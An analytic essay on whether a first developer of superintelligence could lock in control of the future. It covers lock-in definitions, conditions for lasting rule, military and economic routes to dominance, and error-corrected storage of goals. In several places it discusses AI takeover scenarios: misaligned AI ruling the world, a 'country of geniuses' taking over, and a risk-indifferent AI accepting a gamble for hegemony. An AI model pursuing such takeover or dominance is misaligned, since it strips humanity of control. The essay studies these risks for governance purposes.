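# Could the first developer of superintelligence control the future permanently?

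## What it would mean to control the future permanently

Several companies and governments are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Superintelligence would go further and far exceed the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. Some people who want to race towards superintelligence, and some who want to stop the race, think the first lab or state to build it could turn its lead into power over everyone else and then never lose that power. Whether this is feasible is a separate question from how likely anyone is to do it and whether it would be good.

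Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares powerful AI to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In a January 2026 essay, as Fortune (2026) reported, he wrote that such a country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. It might act on its own account or help an existing bad actor. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also worries about governments, because a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse. According to Semafor, he nonetheless thinks democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. This kind of argument is much stronger if losing the race is permanent than if the loser could catch up ten years later, which would make losing bad but survivable.

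No conqueror has ever kept power permanently, but AI might remove three limits that past rulers faced. The philosopher William MacAskill describes these limits in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Past rulers died, they could not choose the values of the next generation, and they could not build institutions that reliably served their goals after their death. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse add that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would let a leader depend on far fewer human supporters.

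All of this assumes that the developer's superintelligence is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its makers intended. A developer whose superintelligence is misaligned gains very little. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) suggests that if people fail to solve alignment, misaligned AI systems are more likely to rule the world than business as usual is to return.

### Four things that could last

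A person's rule lasts if the same individual stays in charge. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s having the technology to upload his mind, or to train an AGI to closely imitate it, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. An organisation's rule lasts if a lab, party or state stays in power even as its leaders change. A set of values lasts if whoever holds power keeps acting on the same goals. The weakest kind of persistence is early influence, where the winner changes the course of history but eventually nobody obeys the winner or shares its aims.

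One of these can easily end while others continue. Suppose the founder of a winning lab sets AGI systems to enforce a constitution, and two years later her deputies throw her out. Her personal rule ends, but the lab's rule continues, and the systems keep enforcing the constitution because their goal is to uphold it, not to serve her. If a parliament then dissolves the lab, the organisation's rule ends too, but the constitution still binds the parliament. The founder's values lose power only if the parliament manages to repeal the constitution, and even then the country may keep borders and institutions that it would never have had without her.

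The founders of the United States are a partly real example of people steering the far future without ruling it. They wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have survived in modified but recognisable form for about 250 years. Forethought's essay raises the possibility that the US wins the race to superintelligence and that AGI-enforced institutions then preserve those values indefinitely. In that case, the founders would have steered the far future in a direction they would have liked.

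MacAskill considers the persistence of values much more important than that of a particular individual or regime. That makes sense if the question is how good the future will be. The distinction also matters for judging whether the first developer could stay in control, because the strongest arguments in this literature concern values and institutions. For example, an argument that a constitution could last a million years does not show that its author could last that long.

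Finnveden and colleagues use "permanently" to mean until the civilisation itself ends, rather than literally forever, because usable energy eventually runs out. They are also interested in anything that lasts for at least millions of years.

### Definitions of lock-in

This kind of persistence is usually called lock-in. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) compares society to hot glass, which may cool and set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), part of a critical series on the book, describes the underlying claims as contentious: that society is fairly plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that early plasticity gives way to rigidity. The comparison also doesn't specify what it would mean for a society to have "set".

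Some definitions of permanence depend on whether anyone is still able to change the outcome. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", which might be extinction, a collapse without recovery, or a dystopia without escape. Finnveden and colleagues quote his criterion as the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". The EA Forum's *Value lock-in* similarly requires that the values in charge "can no longer be altered". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts the disempowerment of people living under AI as permanent only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it.

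Finnveden and colleagues consider a feature of the world locked in at some moment if its long-run fate was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial chance afterwards. They mean the chances that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours. Their main concern is global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

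Suppose a dictator rules the world and could step down tomorrow but never will. If lock-in means that nobody can change things, whether his rule is locked in depends on whose abilities count, since his subjects can't change anything but he could change everything with one order. This is roughly why Finnveden and colleagues reject Ord's definition. To apply it, an analyst would first have to settle which entities have which options, and that is hard when an entity has been built not to want certain changes. For example, it is unclear whether an AI system that will never want to amend the constitution is able to amend it. Under Finnveden and colleagues' own definition, the dictator's rule is locked in if an informed observer can predict that he will stay in power and that his aims will not change, regardless of what he is free to do.

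A dictator who has not decided what to do with his power is harder to classify. He might hand it to a parliament in ten years, so the outcome is still open even though no one else has any say in it. MacAskill still counts the start of such a dictatorship as an event with lasting effects, because a dictator may well want to entrench himself and never has to hear an opposing argument.

MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An effect qualifies if it could easily not have happened, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes the future's expected value. He thinks the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* is the best available, but notes that it has no clear cutoff, because someone must decide how much uncertainty is "notable". He expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century.

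Neither of these broader concepts is the same as control. On the predictive definition, human extinction is a lock-in event, and so is a scattering of independent space colonies so wide that global coordination becomes permanently impossible, but neither outcome has a ruler. Conversely, an immortal tyrant with unpredictable whims would control the future while locking in little except his own position. The definition closest to the popular fear is Holden Karnofsky's on his blog Cold Takes, which explicitly includes who is in power, fixed indefinitely and "plausibly for billions of years". For the winner of a race, the useful test is whether we can predict, after the victory, that the winner or the goals it chose will very likely still be in charge after an extremely long time.

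### The claim in *AGI and Lock-in*

The fullest argument that something like this is feasible comes from Finnveden and colleagues. It has three parts, all of which take AGI as given:

1. People will be able to preserve very detailed specifications of values and goals far into the future with no loss of information.
2. With enough investment, they will be able to build AGI-based institutions that very probably pursue those values, competently and faithfully, until something external stops them or the values themselves call for a stop.
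3. If a large majority of the world's powers, economic and military, agree to found such an institution and equip it to defend itself, it could carry on for at least millions of years and perhaps for trillions.

Finnveden and colleagues assume AI at roughly human level, because people understand it better than superintelligence and the argument requires nothing more capable. They do not claim that stability would be possible as soon as AGI arrives, since developing suitably stable systems could take longer. They also think that lock-in requires only a fairly easy version of alignment. The systems do not have to be much smarter than humans, and their values only have to be close enough to the intended ones. The systems also do not have to compete with unaligned AI, because an institution that already dominates the world can ban its rivals' systems and study its own for as long as it likes.

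They call the arguments about preserving information and preventing outside disruption "solid", but they are less sure that AI systems would stay faithful to the stored goals. Although they know of no credible objection to total stability, they admit that they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift.

Their confidence also varies with the span of time. They are especially confident about millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could last that long by giving up all growth and new technology to avoid change. Over billions of years it would have to leave Earth, might meet aliens, and would face physical events that people may not be able to predict after only a few centuries of science. They give no separate figure for billions of years. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they regard a probability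 of at least 20% as fairly robust. These probabilities are for whether such a society could exist, not whether anyone will build one.

A single lab or state would start from a much weaker position than the institution Finnveden and colleagues describe. They assume that most of the world's power is behind the institution from the start, and their argument that it could suppress later challengers assumes uncontested military and economic dominance. A lab or state would first have to gain that dominance over governments that never agreed to be ruled. Alignment would also be harder, because during the race it could not forbid rival systems or spend decades inspecting its own, and the AI it relies on to pull ahead may be far smarter than the people checking it.

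A lone winner that can impose its goals does have one advantage, since it needs no agreement with other actors. Finnveden and colleagues regard reaching such agreement as a significantly larger obstacle to lock-in than economic cost. According to MacAskill's Forethought essay, an actor might gain that much power if AI progress feeds on itself, because even a small lead could soon become decisive. He allows that the resulting hegemon might be a company, but he mainly expects one country or a coalition of allies to become far more powerful than all the others. *AGI and Lock-in* gives no probability that one lab or one state could achieve lock-in alone, and its 20% figure should not be used as one.

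### Nine conditions

For a lab or state to win the race and then rule for good, roughly nine things have to be true:

1. **Dominance.** The winner becomes stronger than any opposition that could form against it. The world is then a singleton, an order with a single decision-making agency at the top.
2. **Exact storage.** The winner's goal survives as information, without corruption.
3. **Stable meaning.** AI systems keep applying the goal as its authors meant it, while the systems learn and the world changes.
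4. **Enforcement.** The winner can detect and stop rebellions, rival weapons programmes and attempts to escape its reach.
5. **Loyal AI.** The systems that do the work reliably serve the winner, whatever anyone else orders.
6. **Settled command.** The people inside the winning lab or state agree on whose instructions the AI follows.
7. **Survival of the rulers' deaths.** Power passes on intact, or the rulers do not die.
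8. **A very low risk of collapse.** The chance of the regime ending in any given year is so small that it stays small when added up over an enormous number of years.
9. **Continued will.** Whoever holds power keeps wanting to hold it.

Reach across space joins the list for spans longer than the Earth's habitable life, or earlier if a rival could escape to another star.

If the nine conditions were independent and each had an 80% chance of holding for the whole period, the chance that all nine would hold would be about 13% (0.8⁹). At 95% each it would be 63%, and at 50% each about one in 500. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, but the calculation shows that a case can be weak overall even when every step looks strong.

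But the conditions are not independent, and multiplying their probabilities as if they were can be badly misleading. If nine conditions each have an 80% chance, the chance that all hold could be anywhere from zero to 80%, depending on how they are correlated. Many are plausibly positively correlated. Good tools for reading an AI system's internal workings, for example, would help with loyalty, stable meaning and enforcement. Suppose that dominance, loyal AI, settled command and continued will each have an independent 80% chance, and that a winner with all four would have an independent 95% chance of meeting each of the other five. The chance that all nine hold is then about 32%, more than double the 13% from treating them all as independent 80% chances. Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. An institution that halts technology to keep its goal from shifting may never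 be able to leave a dying Earth.

Some conditions can also substitute for others. If defending territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it, a state could keep its own share of the world forever without dominating the rest, though it would then control only part of the future. A ruler who hands authority to an AGI with fixed goals does not need to live forever or even keep wanting power. MacAskill suggests that a regime able to design its citizens to endorse it would not need to watch them. The conditions also don't all have to be met on the first day, since a ruler who is secure for ten years can use that time to secure a longer period (MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity").

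The number of conditions required depends on what is meant to last. Personal rule needs all nine in some form, while a constitution enforced by AGI doesn't require its author to survive or to keep wanting it. Loyal AI is the hardest condition to replace. The obvious alternative is human supporters, but as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out, a regime can hardly ensure that they stay loyal. If the AI stops being loyal, enforcement fails, and so does any plan to leave an AI system in charge after the ruler dies.

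## How a first developer could become the only power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single agency at the top. According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), that agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it must control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and who gets which territory. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

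A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten. Some of Bostrom's examples have no ruler. Every advanced culture might come to hold the same values, or a moral code that favours its own followers might spread until everyone finds it worthwhile to join. A singleton could also be a machine that people hardly notice because it enforces a few background rules and otherwise leaves them alone.

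Bostrom thinks life from Earth will, more likely than not, eventually form a singleton. He points out that human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. Better surveillance, lie detection and AI could extend that trend, although cryptography might work against it. Independent powers may also be unable to solve some problems, such as arms races, which could increase support for a singleton. That support could grow especially after a catastrophe, as the League of Nations and the United Nations both came out of world wars. One agency could also gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology and use it to stop everyone else from catching up.

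Only this last reason is grounds for expecting the first developer of superintelligence to take over. The others are just as consistent with a world federation that governments negotiate in 2500. The historical trend is also less smooth than it looks, since the European colonial empires broke up into dozens of new states in the same century that the United Nations was founded.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage". An actor has one if its advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", according to the definition quoted in Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025). Whether the front-runner gets one depends largely on how quickly AI improves. If the leader's AI system goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few weeks, a rival six months behind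 won't even have reached human level by then. If the same progress takes decades, several projects will probably get there at about the same time.

It is hard to tell, even in hindsight, who has had such an advantage. Commenters under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about Bostrom's book, argued over whether the United States had one in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. One thought the country could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while it built more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that Stalin would probably have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. A third recalled Bostrom's point that a government would probably refuse a gamble with even odds of hegemony and destruction, while an AI system that isn't risk-averse might accept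 it.

### Military and cyber superiority

The most direct route is to disarm everyone else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief that this would work the "dominance doctrine". In this scenario, AI systems first take over AI research, and each generation builds a better one, so the leader's advantage keeps growing. The leader then has its systems build weapons such as coordinated drone swarms, missile defences and cyberattacks that could stop a rival from retaliating. Finally, it shuts down every other AI programme by force or by threat. Some advocates hope instead that a coalition of democracies will get so far ahead that its rivals agree to stop building such systems, in return for a share of the benefits and no interference in their internal affairs.

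Nuclear weapons make the last step very hard. Suppose a rival has 500 warheads, and each has an independent 1% chance of surviving a first strike and getting past the defences. The chance that none gets through is less than 1% (0.99⁵⁰⁰). To have even a 50% chance of stopping them all, the attacker would have to cut each warhead's chance to about one in 720. A cyberattack that disabled the command system could avoid this problem, because one success would stop all 500 warheads.

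The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could reliably neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he thinks countermeasures could defeat attempts to find submarines and mobile launchers or to build a leak-proof missile defence. Rendall and colleagues add that people who speculate about this may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Their comparison is a good reason not to rule out a successful disarming strike, but it doesn't justify relying on one.

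Rivals might also act first. States have started preventive wars when they feared another state was about to gain a decisive lead. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why this might not happen with AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing the other's data centres over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and either country might take a similar risk if it could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. Sabotage could also work without destroying the leading programme, since a three-month delay is enough to remove a three-month lead.

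A winner would therefore want its rivals to notice late or not believe what they see. Very fast progress makes that easier, but it also makes the winner's own position harder to judge. The winner would have to rely on weapons untested in war, against defences it may not fully understand.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A state might also become dominant without attacking anyone, if its economy grew large enough. Forethought considers only the economics of this, not whether other countries would intervene by force.

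Suppose a state produces 25% of world output and doubles its output every year, while the rest of the world doubles its own every two years. If world output starts at 100 units, the two sides then develop as follows:

| Year | The state's output | Everyone else's output | The state's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| 2 | 100 | 150 | 40% |
| 5 | 800 | 424 | 65% |
| 10 | 25,600 | 2,400 | 91% |

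The state's share after *t* years is 2^(*t*/2) ÷ (2^(*t*/2) + 3). It passes one half after just over three years, but takes over sixteen years to reach 99%.

This assumes that nobody steals the state's technology, that its methods don't spread through trade or imitation, and that nobody attacks or blockades it. It also assumes that the difference in growth rates lasts. If, after two years, everyone else also learned to double their output every year, the state's share would stay at 40%. Even after the full ten years, the rest of the world would be 32 times richer than at the start and would still have working nuclear missiles.

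In its essay, Forethought argues that one economy would grow faster than another because, after AGI, a country can turn its output into more workers by building computers and robots, which produce still more output. Forethought models this with an equation in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. A country that is twice as large then grows twice as fast, so even a lead in size alone keeps widening. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

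Trade complicates this, because countries that trade extensively grow more like one large economy. If the United States had 25% of world output and everyone else formed a trading bloc, the bloc would be three times as large and would outgrow the United States. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, either alone or with allies. Forethought thinks a leader could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would put the United States at about 70%. (A 25% share can't itself rise eightfold, but if US output rose from one third of everyone else's to eight thirds, its share would be 73%.) The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

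But no country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, already knows. Forethought replies that even if a sudden end to trade cut every country's output by two-thirds, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. It could recover quickly if output doubled every year, or it could threaten to stop trading to negotiate better terms. But countries might not all lose the same share of their output. A leader that depended on foreign machines to make its AI chips could lose the production that keeps it ahead.

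Forethought finds the spread of technology a more convincing objection. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting technologies that others had invented. AI companies also reveal a lot when they announce or sell their systems, and it is hard to stop a buyer from taking a robot apart. In the essay's example, US-built superintelligence tells German workers how to use existing German factories to build better robots. The United States would own the AI, but the robots would be in Germany and could build the next generation there. The US government could ban companies from selling such help abroad, but the companies would lose revenue and perhaps lose customers to Chinese competitors.

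Stealing the AI itself might become harder. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks and spying will fall sharply once AI systems do the research, because no humans will know the important secrets. The commenter thinks even a small country could outgrow the rest if it has a large enough head start and nobody attacks it or imposes a very strong embargo. The argument about secrecy is a better reply to the worry about spies than to the worry about German factories. Copiers might still fall behind if each design is obsolete by the time they have built it, but they would not have to match the leader to build a useful deterrent.

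Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely version is a US-led bloc that outgrows authoritarian countries by extending its current controls on chip exports. Members of a bloc would share the gains, though, and might worry about being excluded later. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could prevent this, and that a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

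### A company's chances

A single company would find all of this harder. Forethought estimates that the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. Suppose a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months before a competitor catches up. To overtake everyone else, it would have to double its capital every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. At one doubling a year, which is roughly what Forethought expects just after AGI, it would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months. Forethought later updated its essay to say that faster doubling is more plausible if AI has already gone through a long burst of self-improvement, but it still calls the outcome unlikely.

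Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. A drone designed in an afternoon still needs motors, batteries, a factory and someone willing to sell the materials. AI systems could speed up each stage, but robots take time to build other robots. A new factory is also much easier for a rival to find than a new algorithm.

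A rich company may also be unable to defend its wealth. In the comments under KatjaGrace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that governments would be more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than the firm would be to steal the world's resources without serious repercussions. He allowed for an exception if AI research capacity suddenly became the most valuable resource in the world, because a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could then have 90%. He thought this was not too likely, and that it would matter most if it took everyone by surprise.

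### Claiming the solar system

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A state that captured the rest could make other countries economically insignificant without taking any of their territory. Forethought suggests that a country could use a temporary lead in technology, wealth or military power to seize almost all the resources of the solar system, and perhaps then prevent others from reaching the resources beyond it.

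It is less clear that this would help a country become dominant in the first place. If a country with 60% of world output can claim only 60% of the new resources, its share doesn't change. Other countries would have good reason to stop it from taking more, although Forethought suggests the country might reassure them with a credible promise to respect their sovereignty. Its share could rise if it arrived first and could keep everyone else out.

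Even without that advantage, claims in space could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Growth from new technology must eventually slow as a state approaches the limits of what is physically possible, and then other states can catch up. Suppose that after ten years the state in the example has 91% of world output and claims the same share of the energy and materials in space. It would still own that share after the others matched its technology.

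Launch capacity matters most at the beginning. If a state could launch machines that build more machines from asteroids or lunar rock, it would no longer have to send most of its equipment from Earth. A rival that arrived with the same starting equipment after the leader's industry had doubled three times would have an eighth as much industry. The leader could try to keep rivals out of space entirely by destroying their launch sites, but it would also need military superiority to do that. Forethought doesn't estimate how much launch capacity this would require.

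The expansion would also take time. Even an industry that already used all the sunlight reaching the Earth would need about 30 doublings to grow a billionfold, or three decades at one doubling a year. Rivals would have those decades to follow, negotiate or attack. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting work early on a legal framework for property in space. Such rules could limit a winner only while other countries are strong enough to enforce them.

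### How long AI leads last now

So far, leads between AI models have been short. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that GPT-4 topped Epoch's index of model capabilities for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leader has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Chinese models have trailed American ones by longer, an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI.

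In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong takes a shrinking lead as a sign that AI is no longer a winner-take-all business. He is writing about today's market, and the same seven-week lead could matter much more if progress were faster. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index has been rising by 14 points a year, so a seven-week lead is about two points. If AI systems sped up research tenfold, it would be about 19 points, roughly the gap between o1 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out 16 months apart. But faster research might also help the followers, and then the lead could shrink to a few days. We can't tell from today's figures which would happen, because nobody has yet seen competition between labs whose AI systems do nearly all the research.

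AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* disputes the common view that gradual progress rules out a single winner. On that view, inventions spread through trade and theft, other projects stay close behind, and coalitions form against the leader. This describes the current race fairly well, but it would stop being true if the leader could keep its inventions to itself or act before a coalition formed.

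### Winning once and holding on

The first developer would need dominance to control everything, but achieving dominance is no evidence that it will last. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs in 1945, but the Soviet Union tested its own four years later.

The winner can also lose its advantage without making any mistakes. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require safety from future attacks as well as existing ones. Exclusive ownership of the solar system would be harder to lose than a lead in weapons, but it would still need defending.

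Some threats would come from the winner's own side. A government that owned 99.9% of the solar system could still lose it to its own generals. Bostrom says that a singleton "might be perpetually stable", but only if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. Amadori and colleagues say it is unclear whether a state that wins the race could remain stable.

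## Storing a goal without error for a billion years

A winner that wants its goal to outlast it has to record the goal somewhere. People have used writing for this for about five thousand years, and it works well enough that the people who wrote the Bible still influence the world. But as Finnveden and colleagues point out, nobody can now determine what those writers would have thought about moral problems that new technologies have created, because they didn't write down enough of their views.

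Suppose a constitution bans "weapons of mass destruction", and 500 years later someone designs a virus that hurts nobody but makes people obedient. The founders never discussed anything like it. A court could search their letters and speeches, but it would have to guess whether the ban covers the virus. More accurate copies of the constitution wouldn't help, because the original doesn't contain the answer.

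### What a stored mind would add

Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing minds that could answer such questions. A whole-brain emulation, if anyone can build one, would be a computer model of a person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person did. The court could start up a founder's emulation, describe the virus to it and ask it the question. Without emulation, the founders could give an AI system extensive data about themselves and discuss edge cases with it at length, so it could later predict what they would have said.

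An AI system's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it responds, are already easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or two terabytes. That is enough space for more than 400,000 plain-text Bibles.

An emulation would preserve the founder as she was on the day of the scan, along with any mistakes in the scan. Her answer might depend on how the court describes the virus and what it tells her about the last 500 years. She would also want things for herself. Finnveden and colleagues note that copies of one person could come into conflict because each would pursue its own happiness. They expect newly designed AI systems to give their makers more control over the goal than emulations would.

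The weights are also useless without the program that runs them and a chip, real or simulated, that can execute the program. A court with only the weights would be in the same position as archaeologists with Linear A, a Cretan script that nobody can read.

### Copies and majority votes

Bits in computer memory occasionally flip by accident, for example when a cosmic ray hits them. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, John von Neumann (1952) calculated what happens if nobody repairs such faults. If a memory cell flips with chance ε at each step, the chance that it is right after *s* steps is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^*s*. If the chance of a flip is one in a million each year, the cell has a 57% chance of being right after a million years and a 50% chance, the same as guessing, after a billion.

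The simplest remedy is to keep several copies, compare them regularly, and reset any copy that disagrees with the majority. An error then gets through only if more than half of the copies of the same bit fail between two comparisons. With *B* bits, *n* copies of each (an odd number), a chance *p* that a copy fails in a year, and yearly repairs for *T* years, the expected number of errors is:

*B* × *T* × Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *k* = *n*

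Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* copies out of *n*. Suppose the winner wants to store 10¹⁵ bits (about 60 of the models above) for a billion years, and each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each year. Then *B* × *T* is 10²⁴. With three copies, two have to fail in the same year. There are three ways to choose them, so the chance is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per bit per year. With eleven copies, six have to fail, and there are 462 ways to choose them. Cases where more copies fail are rare enough to ignore.

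| Copies | Failures needed in one year | Chance per bit per year | Expected errors in a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10¹² |
| 5 | 3 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 10 million |
| 7 | 4 | 3.5 × 10⁻²³ | 35 |
| 9 | 5 | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.00013 |
| 11 | 6 | 4.6 × 10⁻³⁴ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Three copies would leave about three errors per thousand bits, while eleven copies would leave about a one in two billion chance of even a single error.

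Comparing the copies regularly matters as much as having them. If the winner's archivists compared the eleven copies only once a century, they should expect about five errors, ten billion times as many as with yearly repairs. If six copies of a bit fail together, the next repair makes things worse by changing the five correct copies to match them, which leaves no record in the archive that the bit was ever different.

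When Finnveden and colleagues posted their argument online in October 2022, a reader asked how much extra storage a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) would need to have less than a 1% chance of an error in a billion years. Finnveden answered with a similar calculation, assuming daily repairs and a failure rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day. With one copy, any given bit has a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years without a flip. Three copies still leave about a million errors in the petabyte, but five give a 99.99% chance of no errors. He needs fewer copies than the table shows because he assumes memory that fails about 180 times less often and is repaired every day. To protect against accidents such as earthquakes, he would also keep all five copies at each of five sites, for a total of 25 petabytes.

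The winner only has to store a few crucial files 25 times over, such as the goal and the minds that interpret it. Storing everything this way would take a lot of resources, and a state that did so might fall behind its rivals.

### Codes that need less space

Plain repetition wastes a lot of space. A more compact method adds check bits that each depend on several bits of the message. For example, four message bits can share three check bits, each of which records whether a different group of message bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If one of the seven bits flips, the pattern of failed checks shows which one. Three checks can pass or fail in eight ways, just enough to cover an error in any one of the seven bits and the case of no error.

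Claude Shannon's noisy-channel theorem of 1948 sets the limit on how efficient such codes can be. If each bit flips independently with chance *p*, a long enough code can make the chance of error as small as its designer likes, provided it stores more than 1/(1 − *H*) bits per message bit, where *H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). If the chance of a flip between repairs is one in a million, *H* is about 0.000021, so a million message bits need only about 21 extra bits in principle, compared with ten million for eleven copies. Even if 10% of the bits flipped between repairs, fewer than two stored bits per message bit would be enough.

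The theorem doesn't give a method for constructing these codes, but Finnveden and colleagues say the best current ones come close to the limit.

### Repairs by unreliable machines

Shannon's theorem assumes that encoding and decoding are free of errors. But a real repair machine has faulty parts, and so does the computer that runs a stored mind. Von Neumann's lectures were about how to get reliable results from such parts.

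His first method is to run the same calculation on three machines and take a majority vote. If each machine has probability η of being wrong and the voting device has probability ε of failing, the final answer is wrong with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). Repeated votes can keep errors under control only if ε is less than one in six. If the voting device fails 1% of the time, for example, the error rate settles at about 1.03%. It can't fall below 1%, because the last voting device can itself fail.

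To get around this, von Neumann carried each signal on a bundle of parallel lines. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its lines are active and "no" if at most 7% are. If the share of active lines drifts towards the middle, extra components push it back towards all or none, whichever is nearer. If each part fails 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 lines goes wrong about 3% of the time, and a bundle of 10,000 lines goes wrong less than once in a billion operations.

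A longer calculation has more chances for errors, but the hardware needed to prevent them grows slowly for each operation. Suppose each extra unit of hardware per operation cuts the error rate tenfold. If a calculation of 10²⁰ operations needs 23 units per operation to keep the expected number of errors below one in a thousand, a calculation a million times longer needs only 29. In general, a calculation with *w* operations needs redundancy in proportion to log *w*, so the total work grows as *w* log *w*.

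Von Neumann thought his method impractical for the computers of 1952. A machine with 2,500 vacuum tubes would have needed about 14,000 lines in each bundle to run for eight hours between errors. Today's hardware is so reliable that engineers rarely correct errors in computation except in especially important applications.

In *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata* (1986), the computer scientist Péter Gács pointed out that von Neumann also had to assume that the complicated wiring between his components never failed. Gács designed a row of simple processors, each connected only to its neighbours, that can compute reliably even though every processor sometimes makes mistakes. The error-correction system exists only in software, so it also has to repair itself. This is closer to what a winner would need, because the winner's repair program would also be a file that could become corrupted.

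Long-term memory takes fewer resources than computation. *Reliable Information Storage in Memories Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968) posed von Neumann's problem for storage. According to Gács, Taylor showed that year that the number of unreliable parts need only grow in proportion to the number of bits, and Kuznetsov later extended the storage time so that it grows exponentially with the size of the memory. But Gács explains that a memory of fixed size, built from parts that can always fail, cannot keep even one bit for longer than a time exponential in its size. No finite archive is therefore strictly permanent, though doubling its size could roughly square how long it lasts.

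### When all the copies fail together

These calculations assume that faults are independent. Von Neumann called his own version of this assumption unrealistic, because a part's chance of failure could depend on its age, its surroundings and what it had done before. One hot summer, for example, could weaken every drive in a building.

Suppose some event would destroy all eleven copies and has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening each year. The chance that it happens is 0.1% over a million years and 63% over a billion years (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹)). The billion-year figure is more than a billion times the chance that random faults cause a single error in the same archive. Adding a twelfth copy would not help if the event destroyed it too. To get the risk over a billion years below 1%, the winner would have to make such an event about a hundred times less likely.

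The obvious way to do that is to spread the copies out. Finnveden and colleagues argue that the winner would easily notice a local disaster and could replace each lost copy from the others, so only a global catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all. Copies around other stars might survive even a catastrophe on Earth. Finnveden's backup calculation assumes that each of the five sites has a 0.1% chance of losing its copy on any given day. If the winner replaces lost copies within a day, there is a 99.96% chance that at least one copy survives throughout a billion years.

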